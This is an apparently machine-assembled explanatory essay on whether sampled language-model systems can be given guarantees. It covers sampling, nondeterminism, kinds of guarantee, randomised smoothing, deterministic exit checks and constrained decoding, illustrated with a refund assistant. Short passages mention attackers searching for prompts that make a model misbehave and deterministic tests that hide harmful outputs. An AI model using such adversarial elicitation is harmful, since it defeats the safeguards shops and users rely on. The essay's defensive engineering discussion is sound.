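# Can probabilistic AI systems be given reliable guarantees, and how much reliability is enough?

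## How language models sample text, and why some conclude that nothing can be guaranteed

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary based on all the text so far. Separate software then picks the next token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. Because of sampling, a chatbot can give two different answers to the same question.

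Companies now let such systems act as well as talk, for example by issuing refunds, writing and running code, and operating other software. An occasional wrong output can then cost money or hurt someone, so people in safety engineering, computer security and AI research ask whether anyone can give a guarantee for a system that works by random draws. A guarantee here is a statement that a property holds, always or with a stated probability, under stated assumptions. Some of these people answer no, and a few also conclude that no meaningful control over these systems is possible.

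Suppose an online shop uses an assistant built on a language model to handle 100,000 refund requests a day. The assistant reads each customer's message, decides on an amount and sends it to the payment system. The shop's one firm rule is that no refund may exceed $200.

### From scores to a random choice

The network inside a language model gives each token a score, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a token $v$ with score $s(v)$ it reads

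$$P(v) = \frac{e^{s(v)/\tau}}{\sum_{u} e^{s(u)/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to one. The number $\tau$ is the temperature. A low temperature widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens, and a high one narrows them.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, illustrate this with a vocabulary of just three tokens, whose scores are 3, 2 and 0. Suppose that the three tokens are amounts the refund assistant might write after a dollar sign: 50, 80 and 900. The formula then gives these probabilities:

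| Setting | 50 (score 3) | 80 (score 2) | 900 (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Temperature 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Temperature 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |
| Temperature 1, top-p at 0.9 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0 |

At temperature 1, the assistant would write 900 about once in 28 requests. (A real model would usually give such an implausible amount a much lower score, but the arithmetic is the same.) At temperature 0.1, the chance falls to about one in ten trillion. It never reaches zero at any positive temperature, because the exponential function is always positive. It reaches zero only in the limit as the temperature approaches zero, where the software always chooses the token with the highest score instead of drawing at random. This method, called greedy decoding, is deterministic, meaning that the same scores always lead to the same text.

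The last row of the table shows another way a token's probability can become zero. Sampling from the full vocabulary occasionally produces a token so improbable that the text reads unnaturally. The usual remedy, as *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) explains, is to choose a subset of the vocabulary at each step and set the probability of every other token to zero. In top-p sampling, which *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) traces to Holtzman and colleagues, the subset is the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. If $p$ is 0.9, the token 50 isn't enough on its own, because its probability is 70.5%. Adding 80 brings the total to about 96%, so the software keeps those two tokens, sets the probability of 900 to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%.

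Top-p removes improbable tokens, whether or not they are harmful. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives an example: after the words "My name", the older model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so a threshold of 0.95 deletes "was", even though "My name was" is good English. Top-p can also keep a wrong token. If a customer's message mentions $900 four times, 900 may become the likeliest token, and top-p will keep it. Users cannot always adjust these settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores any temperature or top-p value that a customer sends.

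### The argument in four premises

With the mechanism in view, the argument against control is easy to state:

1. A language model draws its outputs at random.
2. So every harmful output has some probability above zero.
3. So no control can guarantee that the harmful output will not occur.
4. Only a control that guarantees this is meaningful.

Therefore no meaningful control exists.

The second premise is true of plain softmax sampling, a common default that engineers can change. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the probability of a whole output, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities, is also positive. The premise stops being true once the software sets some tokens' probabilities to zero. Top-p sampling already does this, though without regard to harm, and the general scheme that Ji and colleagues set out also allows hard restrictions that exclude chosen continuations.

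"Above zero" also leaves the size open. The shop handles 36.5 million requests a year. If each carries a one-in-a-million chance of an excessive refund, the shop should expect about 36 of them a year. If the chance is one in a trillion, it should expect one in roughly 27,000 years. Both numbers satisfy the premise. (Harmful outputs can take many wordings, and their probabilities add up, so nobody should assume the smaller figure just because each single wording is unlikely.)

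The third premise mistakenly treats what the model writes as what the whole system does. The refund assistant can write "900" without the shop paying $900 if another program controls whether a refund is paid. The fourth premise is a judgement about what people should accept, so facts about sampling cannot settle it.

### Who argues this way

Hardly anyone defends all four premises as stated here. People hold versions of the argument, usually for one industry, and most of these versions don't reach its conclusion.

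For safety engineers, the trouble starts with testing. A conventional test gives a system an input and compares its response with the one the specification requires. If the same input can produce a different response next time, one pass shows little. Chambers (2025) discussed the problem with Google's Gemini in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. His own conclusion was that language models are nondeterministic, that traditional means cannot validate them, and that nobody can build them to a definable standard because even their developers do not fully understand them. He recalled that when a complex controller might misbehave, engineers used to add a separate safety monitor that could force the plant into a safe state. This worked for a chemical reactor because reliable instruments could measure its state, but a car would need another black box just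 to interpret the camera picture.

Chambers nonetheless expects some kind of certification, perhaps based on the volume and variety of training data and on simulator hours without anomalies. He was replying to Peter Ladkin, who said that nobody he knew on the committee revising IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-critical electronics and software, saw any way for a deep neural network to meet the standard's software requirements. But many of the same people were drafting a new document on how to use such networks in critical systems by enclosing them.

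Medicines regulators have proposed requiring repeatable behaviour from some AI systems. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a 2025 draft on AI in drug manufacturing from an international body of medicines inspectorates, allows models that give identical outputs for identical inputs. It says that models that might not, including language models, "should not be used" where they directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The rule may not last. For its *Good manufacturing practice* workshop, announced for June and July 2026, the European Medicines Agency asked experts how the annex could accommodate probabilistic models, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, reported a push to replace the ban with risk-based guardrails.

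The best-developed case concerns weapons. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), Mary Cummings argues that governments should forbid the use of generative AI to control, direct or guide any weapon. Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former US Navy fighter pilot, charts AI systems by how far they are from deterministic and how badly people could be hurt if they fail. A robot vacuum cleaner that wanders at random is low on the second axis because its randomness endangers nobody. Generative AI in weapons is high on both axes. She worries about hallucination, in which the model fabricates some or all of its output. She argues that human supervision would not solve the problem, because weapons move too fast and operators who face a stream of false information under time pressure tend to follow the machine.

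Cummings overstates the case when she defines neural networks as non-deterministic in the sense that every run on the same input gives a different output. Greedy decoding is an exception, and the medicines draft is written for trained models that always give the same output for the same input. Much of her evidence on reasoning, such as a 12% success rate at planning, also comes from GPT-4, which newer models far outperform. Her argument can survive both corrections because it does not rest on randomness alone. She also does not ask for perfection, since the ban would last until researchers can model and predict hallucinations and developers have physical ranges for testing. In a later paper, *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, Cummings (2026) still calls generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons, but she now considers a ban on AI in weapons impractical and asks for strict testing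 and certification.

Others each supply one premise of the argument. Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, calls hallucinations an inherent property of these models because they are probabilistic. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that errors compound as an output grows longer. The programmer Simon Willison and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre raise the security objection that an attacker will search for inputs that make the system fail.

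The clearest source for the fourth premise is *Assured Autonomy* (2025) by Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, who come from operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. They write that "almost always safe" is not safe enough in high-stakes settings, since rare failures can account for most of the total harm. They treat this as a reason to build controls rather than as evidence that none exist. In their proposal, a generative model suggests actions, and a separate layer of hard constraints, stress tests and fallbacks decides which ones go through.

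### The version that does not need randomness

If the shop switches to greedy decoding, the same message always gets the same refund, and the first premise is false. The shop is hardly better off, because it still does not know which messages get the wrong refund.

This leads to a stronger argument. Testers cannot try every possible input, because a message of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about $10^{470}$ forms. Nobody has a theory for predicting, from a model's internal numbers, which untested messages will go wrong. The failure rate, meaning the share of uses in which the system does what it must not do, is therefore unknown, and there are no grounds for trusting a control whose failure rate is unknown.

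Cummings also makes this argument, and it is the stronger part of her case. She writes that nobody knows why, when or where language models and self-driving cars will hallucinate, and that no method reliably predicts whether such an error will occur or how large it will be. She thinks hallucinations cannot be eliminated but could perhaps be predicted. For example, if shadows in tunnels turned out to make a car detect obstacles that are not there, brighter headlights might help.

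The crash data in her later paper support her here. Of the self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 that Cummings classified, 50% involved possible false detections, typically a car braking for nothing and being hit from behind. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other road users, 10% involved missed detections, and 7% involved planning mistakes. Designers had anticipated only the last two categories, so about five crashes in six were of kinds that came to light only after the cars went onto public roads. She attributes such failures to the "inherent non-determinism" of neural networks. That seems doubtful, because the designers' problem was not knowing that a shadow could make the car brake, and the car may well brake for the same shadow every time.

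The shop can still estimate the failure rate without testing the other $10^{470}$ messages. It can draw a few thousand at random from those its customers really send and check the refunds, much as a pollster surveys a sample of voters. The estimate holds only if future messages resemble the sample and nobody chooses messages to make the system fail. Most of the real disagreement is about these two conditions, and using the single word "guarantee" tends to hide that.

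### Four kinds of guarantee

Write $P(\text{bad} \mid x)$ for the probability that the system does the forbidden thing when it receives input $x$, and $\varepsilon$ for some small number. People who speak of a guarantee may mean any of the following:

- *Impossibility*: $P(\text{bad} \mid x) = 0$ for every input.
- *A bound for each input*: $P(\text{bad} \mid x) \le \varepsilon$ for every input in a stated set.
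- *A bound on average*: if inputs come from a stated population, the average of $P(\text{bad} \mid x)$ over that population is at most $\varepsilon$.
- *A bound against an opponent*: $P(\text{bad} \mid x) \le \varepsilon$ even for the worst input that an opponent can find and send.

Refunds above the limit are easy to rule out completely. The payment system compares the amount with $200 and rejects anything higher. The model may still write "900" with some probability above zero, at any temperature, but the system will not pay that refund. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the model, only that the comparison contains no mistake, that every payment passes through it, and that only authorised staff can change the limit.

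Suppose the shop has no such check and relies on written instructions to the model. It could run one customer's message 10,000 times and count how often the model gives an amount above $200. This estimates how often that happens for that message, with the same model version, instructions and temperature. Changing any of these can make the estimate invalid. The method is useful when a few fixed inputs matter a great deal, but much less useful when there are 100,000 different messages a day.

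A bound on the average failure rate is easier to obtain, but it can hide requests that fail every time. Suppose that 100 of the shop's 100,000 daily requests always produce an excessive refund because of their wording, and the rest never do. The average failure rate is then 0.1%. The guarantee also assumes that tomorrow's requests come from the same population as the ones the shop tested, but a holiday sale or a faulty product could change that population overnight.

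PIC/S, the medicines inspectors' body, accepts this kind of guarantee for the deterministic models it allows. It asks for test data that represent the full range of intended use, enough data for statistical confidence, and results at least as good as those of the process the model replaces. It also wants manufacturers to monitor the inputs for drift. A model that errs at a known and tolerable rate can pass. So although the PIC/S draft bars random outputs, it does not apply the fourth premise to the models it allows.

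A fraudster who finds wording that makes the model fail will send it all day from new accounts, and the failure rate for those requests will be 100% rather than 0.1%. A bound that held for every possible input would cover this case, but the shop cannot get one by repeatedly running the model on messages it already has. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, within their mathematical framework, any behaviour that a model shows with a probability above zero can be brought out by some prompt.

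A guarantee against an opponent therefore has to specify what the opponent can do: how long the messages can be, whether the fraudster sees the replies, and how many tries are allowed. Even if each try has only a one-in-a-million chance of success, a million independent tries have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The comparison in the payment system still works against a fraudster who can influence only text, because it doesn't use the message.

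Each of these guarantees covers only a property that someone has specified. "No refund above $200" is among the easiest rules to specify. It belongs with what Dai and colleagues call structural constraints, such as capacity limits, as opposed to semantic ones, which concern the content or qualities of an output. Even so, five refunds of $180 pay a customer $900 without breaking the rule, unless someone has added a limit per customer. "Treat customers fairly" is harder to specify because it can't be checked by comparing two numbers. A guarantee about payments also doesn't cover what the assistant writes, so the assistant can still promise a customer $900 in its reply while the payment system blocks the transfer.

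## Why a deterministic system is not thereby reliable

The argument against control starts from the random draw, which greedy decoding (temperature zero) removes. Hosted models still often give different answers to the same question at that setting. Engineers now know why and can remove this variation too, but the model then makes about as many mistakes as before.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

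Greedy decoding turns the same scores into the same text, but a server does not always compute the same scores for the same prompt. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, in a format called floating point, and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4. From left to right, each addition gives 1004, which rounds back to 1000, so the total is 1000. If one processor adds the first pair and another adds the second, their results are 1000 and 8, and the total of 1008 rounds to 1010. Chips usually add with more digits than this, but a large model performs billions of additions for every token.

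A common explanation was that the processors inside a chip run in parallel, so the order of additions depends on which one finishes first. Horace He rejected this explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave exactly the same result every time.

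The main cause is the number of requests that a server handles together. Servers group different customers' requests into batches to save time, and the software divides up each sum according to the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If a request is alone in its batch, two processors each add one pair of numbers. If the batch holds four requests, a single processor adds all four numbers in a request's sum from left to right. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The server is deterministic only given the full list of simultaneous requests, which no customer sees.

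Such small differences change the text only when the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), by Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a model that continues a recipe with "eggs" at a probability of 0.500 or "butter" at 0.499, where rounding can change which one ranks higher. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), Fu, Martínez and colleagues ran four models on Nvidia and Huawei chips. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 barely moved.

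A single near tie between possible next tokens is enough to make whole texts diverge. Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company then replaced the standard kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one.

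The slowdown from determinism has since shrunk. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long, and they can still give inconsistent results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that varied the batch, how the server split up a prompt and its reuse of earlier computations. With Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, all four deterministic configurations tested produced some mismatched scores. The paper's own server, which comes with a machine-checked proof, matched in all 5,488 comparisons. Even this kind of guarantee is limited in scope, and Zhao and colleagues say theirs does not extend to a different type of chip, a new version of the kernels or another number format.

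### The same mistakes every time

Xin and colleagues gave a Qwen model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. With the standard software, load alone changed the text of 790 solutions and the final answer to 33 problems. In SGLang's deterministic mode, nothing changed. Accuracy was about 94% in both cases. The model got between 79 and 83 problems wrong with the standard software, depending on the load, and the same 84 wrong each time in deterministic mode.

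Qin and colleagues call a server deterministic if the same prompt and the same initial sampler state always give identical scores and tokens. They add that this definition does not specify correctness, since a deterministic server can still compute the model's outputs incorrectly.

Their definition also covers servers that sample. Software usually makes its "random" draws by calculating a sequence of numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Suppose the refund assistant handles 100,000 requests a day and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting any request wrong. The shop should expect 100 wrong refunds a day. If an engineer then has the software calculate each message's seed from its text, the assistant becomes deterministic. But about one possible message in a thousand now has a seed that leads to a wrong refund, so the shop should still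 expect 100 wrong refunds a day.

Fixing the seed does change how the errors cluster. Suppose 5,000 customers in a day press a button that sends the same ready-made message. With fresh draws, about five of them get a wrong refund. With the fixed seed, either all 5,000 get a wrong refund or none do. The chance that all do is one in a thousand, so the average is still five. A customer who resends the message after a wrong refund will get the same wrong refund again, whereas a fresh draw would almost certainly have given the right one.

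Unlike a fixed seed, temperature zero makes the model always choose the most likely token. This greedy decoding removes the error if the wrong amount is never the most likely token, but makes the error certain wherever it is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the two effects cancel out. On a true-or-false test, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if that chance was above one half, and always gets the others wrong. The average score stays at 50%. The variance between repeated answers to the same question, 1/6 on average, disappears, but the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is unchanged. Testers can average out the first kind of variance by asking the same questions again, but they need more questions to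 reduce the effect of the second.

If the chances run from 1/3 to 1 instead, temperature zero raises the average score from 67% to 75%. The operator has to measure whether it helps a particular system.

### Consistent, predictable, reliable

A system is predictable if someone can tell beforehand where it will fail. Its reliability is the probability that it does what is required over a stated set of uses. An assistant that refunds $50 to every customer is deterministic and predictable, but it refunds the wrong amount to a customer who is owed $80. The self-driving car that brakes for a shadow may be deterministic without being predictable.

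Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use "reliability" to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure each separately from accuracy. They ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. An agent's consistency on a task is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs in which it completes the task. Five successes score 1, as do five failures, while three successes and two failures score 0.04. Consistency was low across the models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

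Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that fails on known kinds of task from one that fails at random equally often. The difference matters to the refund shop, which could send the known kinds to a member of staff. In the customer-service test they used, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The researchers also prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. That cannot be right for every pair of failure rates, because a shop would surely rather have one unforeseeable error a year than a thousand foreseeable ones a day that it has no staff to catch.

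### When randomness provides the guarantee

Cryptographic software needs large prime numbers and commonly checks candidates with the Miller–Rabin test, a random procedure. To test an odd number $n$, the program writes $n-1$ as $2^s d$, where $d$ is odd. It draws a random whole number $a$ between 2 and $n-2$, divides $a^d$ by $n$, and keeps the remainder. The candidate $n$ passes the round if this remainder is 1 or $n-1$, or if squaring it up to $s-1$ times, taking the remainder after division by $n$ each time, produces $n-1$.

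A prime passes whatever $a$ is. A composite number, one that has smaller factors, passes for at most a quarter of the possible values of $a$. With independent draws, the probability that it survives $k$ rounds is therefore at most $4^{-k}$. For 40 rounds that is

$$4^{-40} = 2^{-80} \approx 8.3 \times 10^{-25},$$

or less than one in a trillion trillion. The bound holds for every composite number, including one that an attacker has picked, provided that the attacker cannot foresee the draws. Taking the randomness out makes the test worse. If the program always uses $a = 2$, the number 2047, which is 23 × 89, passes every time, however often the program repeats the test.

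So a random procedure can have a stronger guarantee than most deterministic software. But the guarantee comes from the theorem about the quarter, and nobody has such a theorem for language models. If the most likely refund for a message is wrong, drawing 40 answers will mostly repeat the same mistake.

Randomised smoothing, a technique from 2019, adds randomness to a deterministic system. An image classifier may label a picture of a stop sign correctly but mislabel it after an attacker changes the pixels by an amount too small to see. To prevent this, the software makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, has the classifier label them all, and returns the label with the most votes. The noisy copies of an altered picture come from almost the same distribution as those of the original, so a small alteration can change the shares of the vote only slightly, however erratic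 the classifier is on single pictures.

The size of the protected region follows from the votes. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_1$ a lower bound on the winning label's share and $p_2$ an upper bound on the runner-up's. In the form given in *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such certificates, the label stays the same for every change to the picture of length less than

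$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With noise of 0.5, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, and shares of 99% and 1%, $r$ is about 1.16. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that allows an attacker to change every value by just under 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps of brightness that an ordinary image file can record.

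The certificate covers only changes of that size, and it guarantees that the label is stable, not that it is correct. It can also be false, because the software estimates the shares from a finite number of noisy copies. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method with deterministic certificates, puts the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1% and describes even that as unsuitable where security is critical. This objection repeats the fourth premise of the argument against control, which is no more compelling here. If every noisy copy gets the same label, doubling the number of copies reduces the chance of a false certificate from one in a thousand to one in a million for the same radius.

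The more serious objection is the amount of computation required. *LipNeXt* puts it at thousands to tens of thousands of classifier runs per picture, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) at tens or hundreds of thousands. The latter also notes that the technique was designed for classification. Votes are easy to count when there is a fixed list of labels, which free text doesn't have.

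### What determinism is good for, and what it can hide

If the server is deterministic and has logged the message, the model version and the seed, an engineer can reproduce a mistake the refund assistant made, change the instructions and check that the same message now gets the right refund. Without determinism, one correct answer after the change might be luck. An auditor can likewise rerun a logged request on the same set-up and confirm that the recorded answer is exactly the one the system gave.

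Identical arithmetic also helps with training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scored samples of its own output, and the training software has to recompute the probabilities of those samples. In one test by Xin and colleagues, rounding made the recomputed probabilities differ from the original ones, and the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 within about 200 steps. When both calculations used identical arithmetic, training stayed stable and the reward reached 0.843.

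Joshi and colleagues nevertheless argue against making determinism the default, partly because it can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a model answers a certain prompt harmfully with probability $q$, but its likeliest answer is harmless. A test at temperature zero records no risk. If users then draw $k$ independent samples, the chance that at least one is harmful is $1-(1-q)^k$. For $q = 1\%$ and 16 samples, this is about 15%. The argument needs only this arithmetic, so it does not depend on the paper's results tables, one of which contains values that Joshi and colleagues describe as simulated.

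Measurements of refusals fit the argument. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that testing each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and it recommends at least ten samples per prompt before deployment. It also recommends temperature zero for safety-critical uses, because models switched between refusing and complying at a rate of 7.8% at that setting, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1.

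The two recommendations are compatible. Testing at temperature zero is misleading if the product samples its outputs. If the product also runs at temperature zero on the same set-up, the test shows what a user who sends that prompt will get. It doesn't show what happens when the prompt is slightly reworded, and an attacker who finds a wording that produces harmful output can rely on it every time. Joshi and colleagues would rather have developers keep the meaning and frequencies of outputs stable. Stable frequencies are what matter for estimating a failure rate.

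### Fixing the check instead of the output

Many uses don't require identical outputs. In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, the programmer Haldar answers the title's objection by arguing that engineers have always built predictable systems from unpredictable parts. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) places the predictable part at the start and end of the process, in what it calls a "deterministic envelope". The process starts from an approved state, and the model may then work in any way, with different steps and drafts on each run. An exit check determines whether the result takes effect. The operator fixes the check's conditions before the run, and the model cannot change them.

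The check covers only properties that matter to later steps. Let $\pi(y)$ stand for those properties of a result $y$. Two results are equivalent when $\pi(y) = \pi(y')$, even if they differ in other ways. Mandl and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that has to make a payment program reject invalid bank account numbers. The result must meet seven conditions. For example, the program must return a particular error code, all existing tests must pass, and the agent must not add unapproved software libraries or change the acceptance tests. In one imagined run, the agent meets all seven conditions. In another, its code works but uses an unapproved library, so the check rejects it. In a third, the code is structured differently from the first run's but meets every condition, so the two results are equivalent.

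How strict the check should be depends on how easily someone can check the result and undo its effects:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Effect can be undone | Wide freedom, automatic acceptance | Acceptance, with samples or a later review |
| Effect cannot be undone | Little freedom, strict check before the effect | Human approval, or no language model |

A refund is hard to recover once the customer has the money. The $200 limit is easy to check, so that check should come before the payment. It is much harder to check whether the customer deserves a refund, so under this scheme a person should approve the refund.

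Some products already work this way. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent writes code in an isolated copy of a project and cannot approve or merge its own changes. But Mandl and colleagues have only proposed the envelope as a general method and have not tested it. It also protects only what its conditions cover. In their example, the conditions don't specify whether the program should accept account numbers in lower-case letters, so one run may produce a program that accepts them and the next a program that rejects them, and both pass. If the system sends an email or deletes a file during the run, that may be impossible to undo by the time the exit check begins. Some coding tools let a second model approve actions, which makes the check itself probabilistic. Mandl and colleagues leave open when such a check can still contain the variation.

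## Constrained decoding: making some outputs impossible

An exit check judges a result after the model has produced it. In constrained decoding, software acts earlier, before each token is generated, and blocks any token that would break a formal rule. Outputs that break the rule then have zero probability, so the second premise of the argument against control is false for them.

Constrained decoding removes tokens according to a grammar, rather than for being improbable, as top-p sampling does. A grammar is a finite set of rules that defines exactly which strings are valid.

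### From a grammar to a mask

Before each token, a program outside the model, usually called an engine, does the following:

1. It works out which position in the grammar the text has reached.
2. It finds every token after which a valid output is still possible.
3. It sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a probability of exactly zero. This step is called masking.
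4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and the sampler draws from them.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, write this as a formula. Let $h$ be the prompt and the text so far, $\pi(v \mid h)$ the model's probability for token $v$, and $A(h)$ the set of tokens that the grammar permits next. The new probability is

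$$q(v \mid h) = \frac{\pi(v \mid h)}{\alpha(h)} \text{ if } v \in A(h), \text{ otherwise } 0, \qquad \alpha(h) = \sum_{u \in A(h)} \pi(u \mid h).$$

The number $\alpha(h)$, the feasible mass, is the total probability that the model gave to permitted tokens before the masking.

Suppose the refund assistant has to fill in an amount field with a whole number of dollars from 1 to 200. An engine can enforce a simple pattern like this with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state with each character it reads. For the amount field it needs seven:

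| Digits so far | Permitted next digit | May the number end here? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | No |
| 1 | 0 to 9 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 to 9 | Yes |
| 3 to 9 | 0 to 9 | Yes |
| 10 to 19 | 0 to 9 | Yes |
| 20 | 0 | Yes |
| 21 to 99, or 100 to 200 | None | Yes |

Suppose the customer's repeated mentions of $900 make 900 the most likely token, with scores of 5 for 900, 3 for 50 and 2 for 80. At temperature 1, the softmax gives 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The engine runs each token through the automaton, one character at a time. The tokens 50 and 80 pass. For 900, the automaton reads 9 and then 0, which puts it in the last row of the table, where no further digit is possible, so the engine masks 900. The feasible mass is 15.6%, and rescaling gives 50 a probability of 73.1% and 80 a probability of 26.9%.

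The outputs the automaton allows don't depend on the customer's message or the model's scores, so no wording or temperature setting can make the system output 900. The guarantee holds for every input, including a fraudster's.

The refund can still be wrong. Some models write numbers one digit at a time, so a model about to write 900 can write 9 and 0 before the constraint blocks the third digit. The customer then gets $90, which nobody intended. The shop can reduce this risk by adding another valid value to the field, such as "refer to staff", but the model has to choose that value before it writes the first digit.

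### Nested structures and awkward tokens

Most of these outputs are in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange records. A JSON record can contain lists of further records, nested to any depth, so the engine can't track which brackets are open with a fixed number of states. A pushdown automaton adds a stack. It puts each opening bracket on top and removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives. After `{"items": [{"price": 50`, the stack holds a brace, a square bracket and another brace. The next bracket to close must be a brace, and the output can't end until the stack is empty.

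When a grammar allows several readings of the same unfinished text, the number of states that a pushdown automaton has to track can grow exponentially. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an Earley parser, a method from 1970. The parser keeps a list of partial readings, each with a rule, the position reached in that rule and the place in the text where the rule began.

Another problem is that token boundaries don't follow the grammar. A single token may contain the last digit of an amount and the brace that closes the record, so the engine has to follow the token's characters out of the amount rule and into the next one. Checking the whole vocabulary this way at every step would be slow. XGrammar and its successor sort the tokens in advance for each state into those that are certainly valid, those that are certainly invalid, and those that run past the end of the current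 rule. Only the last group needs checking while the model is writing. In tests on tool calls, the successor added no more than 6% to the total time.

Mistakes at these boundaries can break the guarantee. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) point out in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* that one earlier method could accept a long token that started correctly and ended incorrectly. Their remedy, token healing, drops a token that runs past the end of the current rule and stores the part that fitted. The next token must begin with that part and continue as the next rule permits.

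### What the providers promise

Developers rarely write grammars by hand. They supply a JSON schema, which describes the fields a record must have and the values each may take, and the engine translates it into a grammar. OpenAI said in its developer guide *Structured outputs* in August 2026 that its models will always produce responses that adhere to the supplied schema. Anthropic guaranteed the same in its own *Structured outputs* in October 2026, through constrained decoding.

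Both companies list exceptions. A refusal made for safety reasons may not fit the schema, and output that reaches the length limit stops there, perhaps in the middle of a record. Anthropic also says that when the schema lists permitted text values, the output may capitalise them differently without producing an error. This could cause problems for a shop whose payment program treats "Refund" and "refund" as different commands.

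The output is therefore guaranteed to have the required form only if it is complete, no stated exception applies, and the engine has translated the schema correctly. Even then, its content may be false or foolish. For example, a record that gives $150 to a customer who never ordered anything is still valid under the schema.

Masking also doesn't ensure that the output ends. OpenAI describes an example in its older JSON mode, which enforces valid JSON but no particular schema. If the developer forgets to ask for JSON in the prompt, the model may write blank space until it reaches the length limit. JSON permits any amount of blank space between symbols, so all of those tokens are valid. The amount field can't continue indefinitely because the automaton stops it after three digits.

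The two services also support different parts of the schema language. OpenAI's accepts a maximum for a number, except with fine-tuned models (ones that a customer has trained further). Anthropic's rejects any schema that contains a maximum. The shop can get round this by making the amount a text field with the pattern `^([1-9][0-9]?|1[0-9][0-9]|200)$`, which is equivalent to the automaton in the table, or by listing all 200 amounts as permitted values.

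### Accepting a schema and enforcing it

An engine that accepts a schema but fails to enforce part of it is worse than one that rejects the schema, because the developer believes in a guarantee that doesn't exist. A rejection is inconvenient, but the developer finds out at once. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) measured the two failures separately.

They collected almost 10,000 schemas, most of them from real software, and tested six engines. For each schema, the model wrote one output and a separate program validated it. Declared coverage is the share of schemas that an engine accepted without an error. Empirical coverage is the share for which the output was also valid. Dividing the second by the first gives the compliance rate, which estimates how far a developer can trust an engine that has accepted a schema. For long schemas from GitHub, with 100 to 500 fields, the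 results were:

| Engine | Declared coverage | Empirical coverage | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 60% | 41% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 61% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 69% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 47% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 9% | 9% | 100% |

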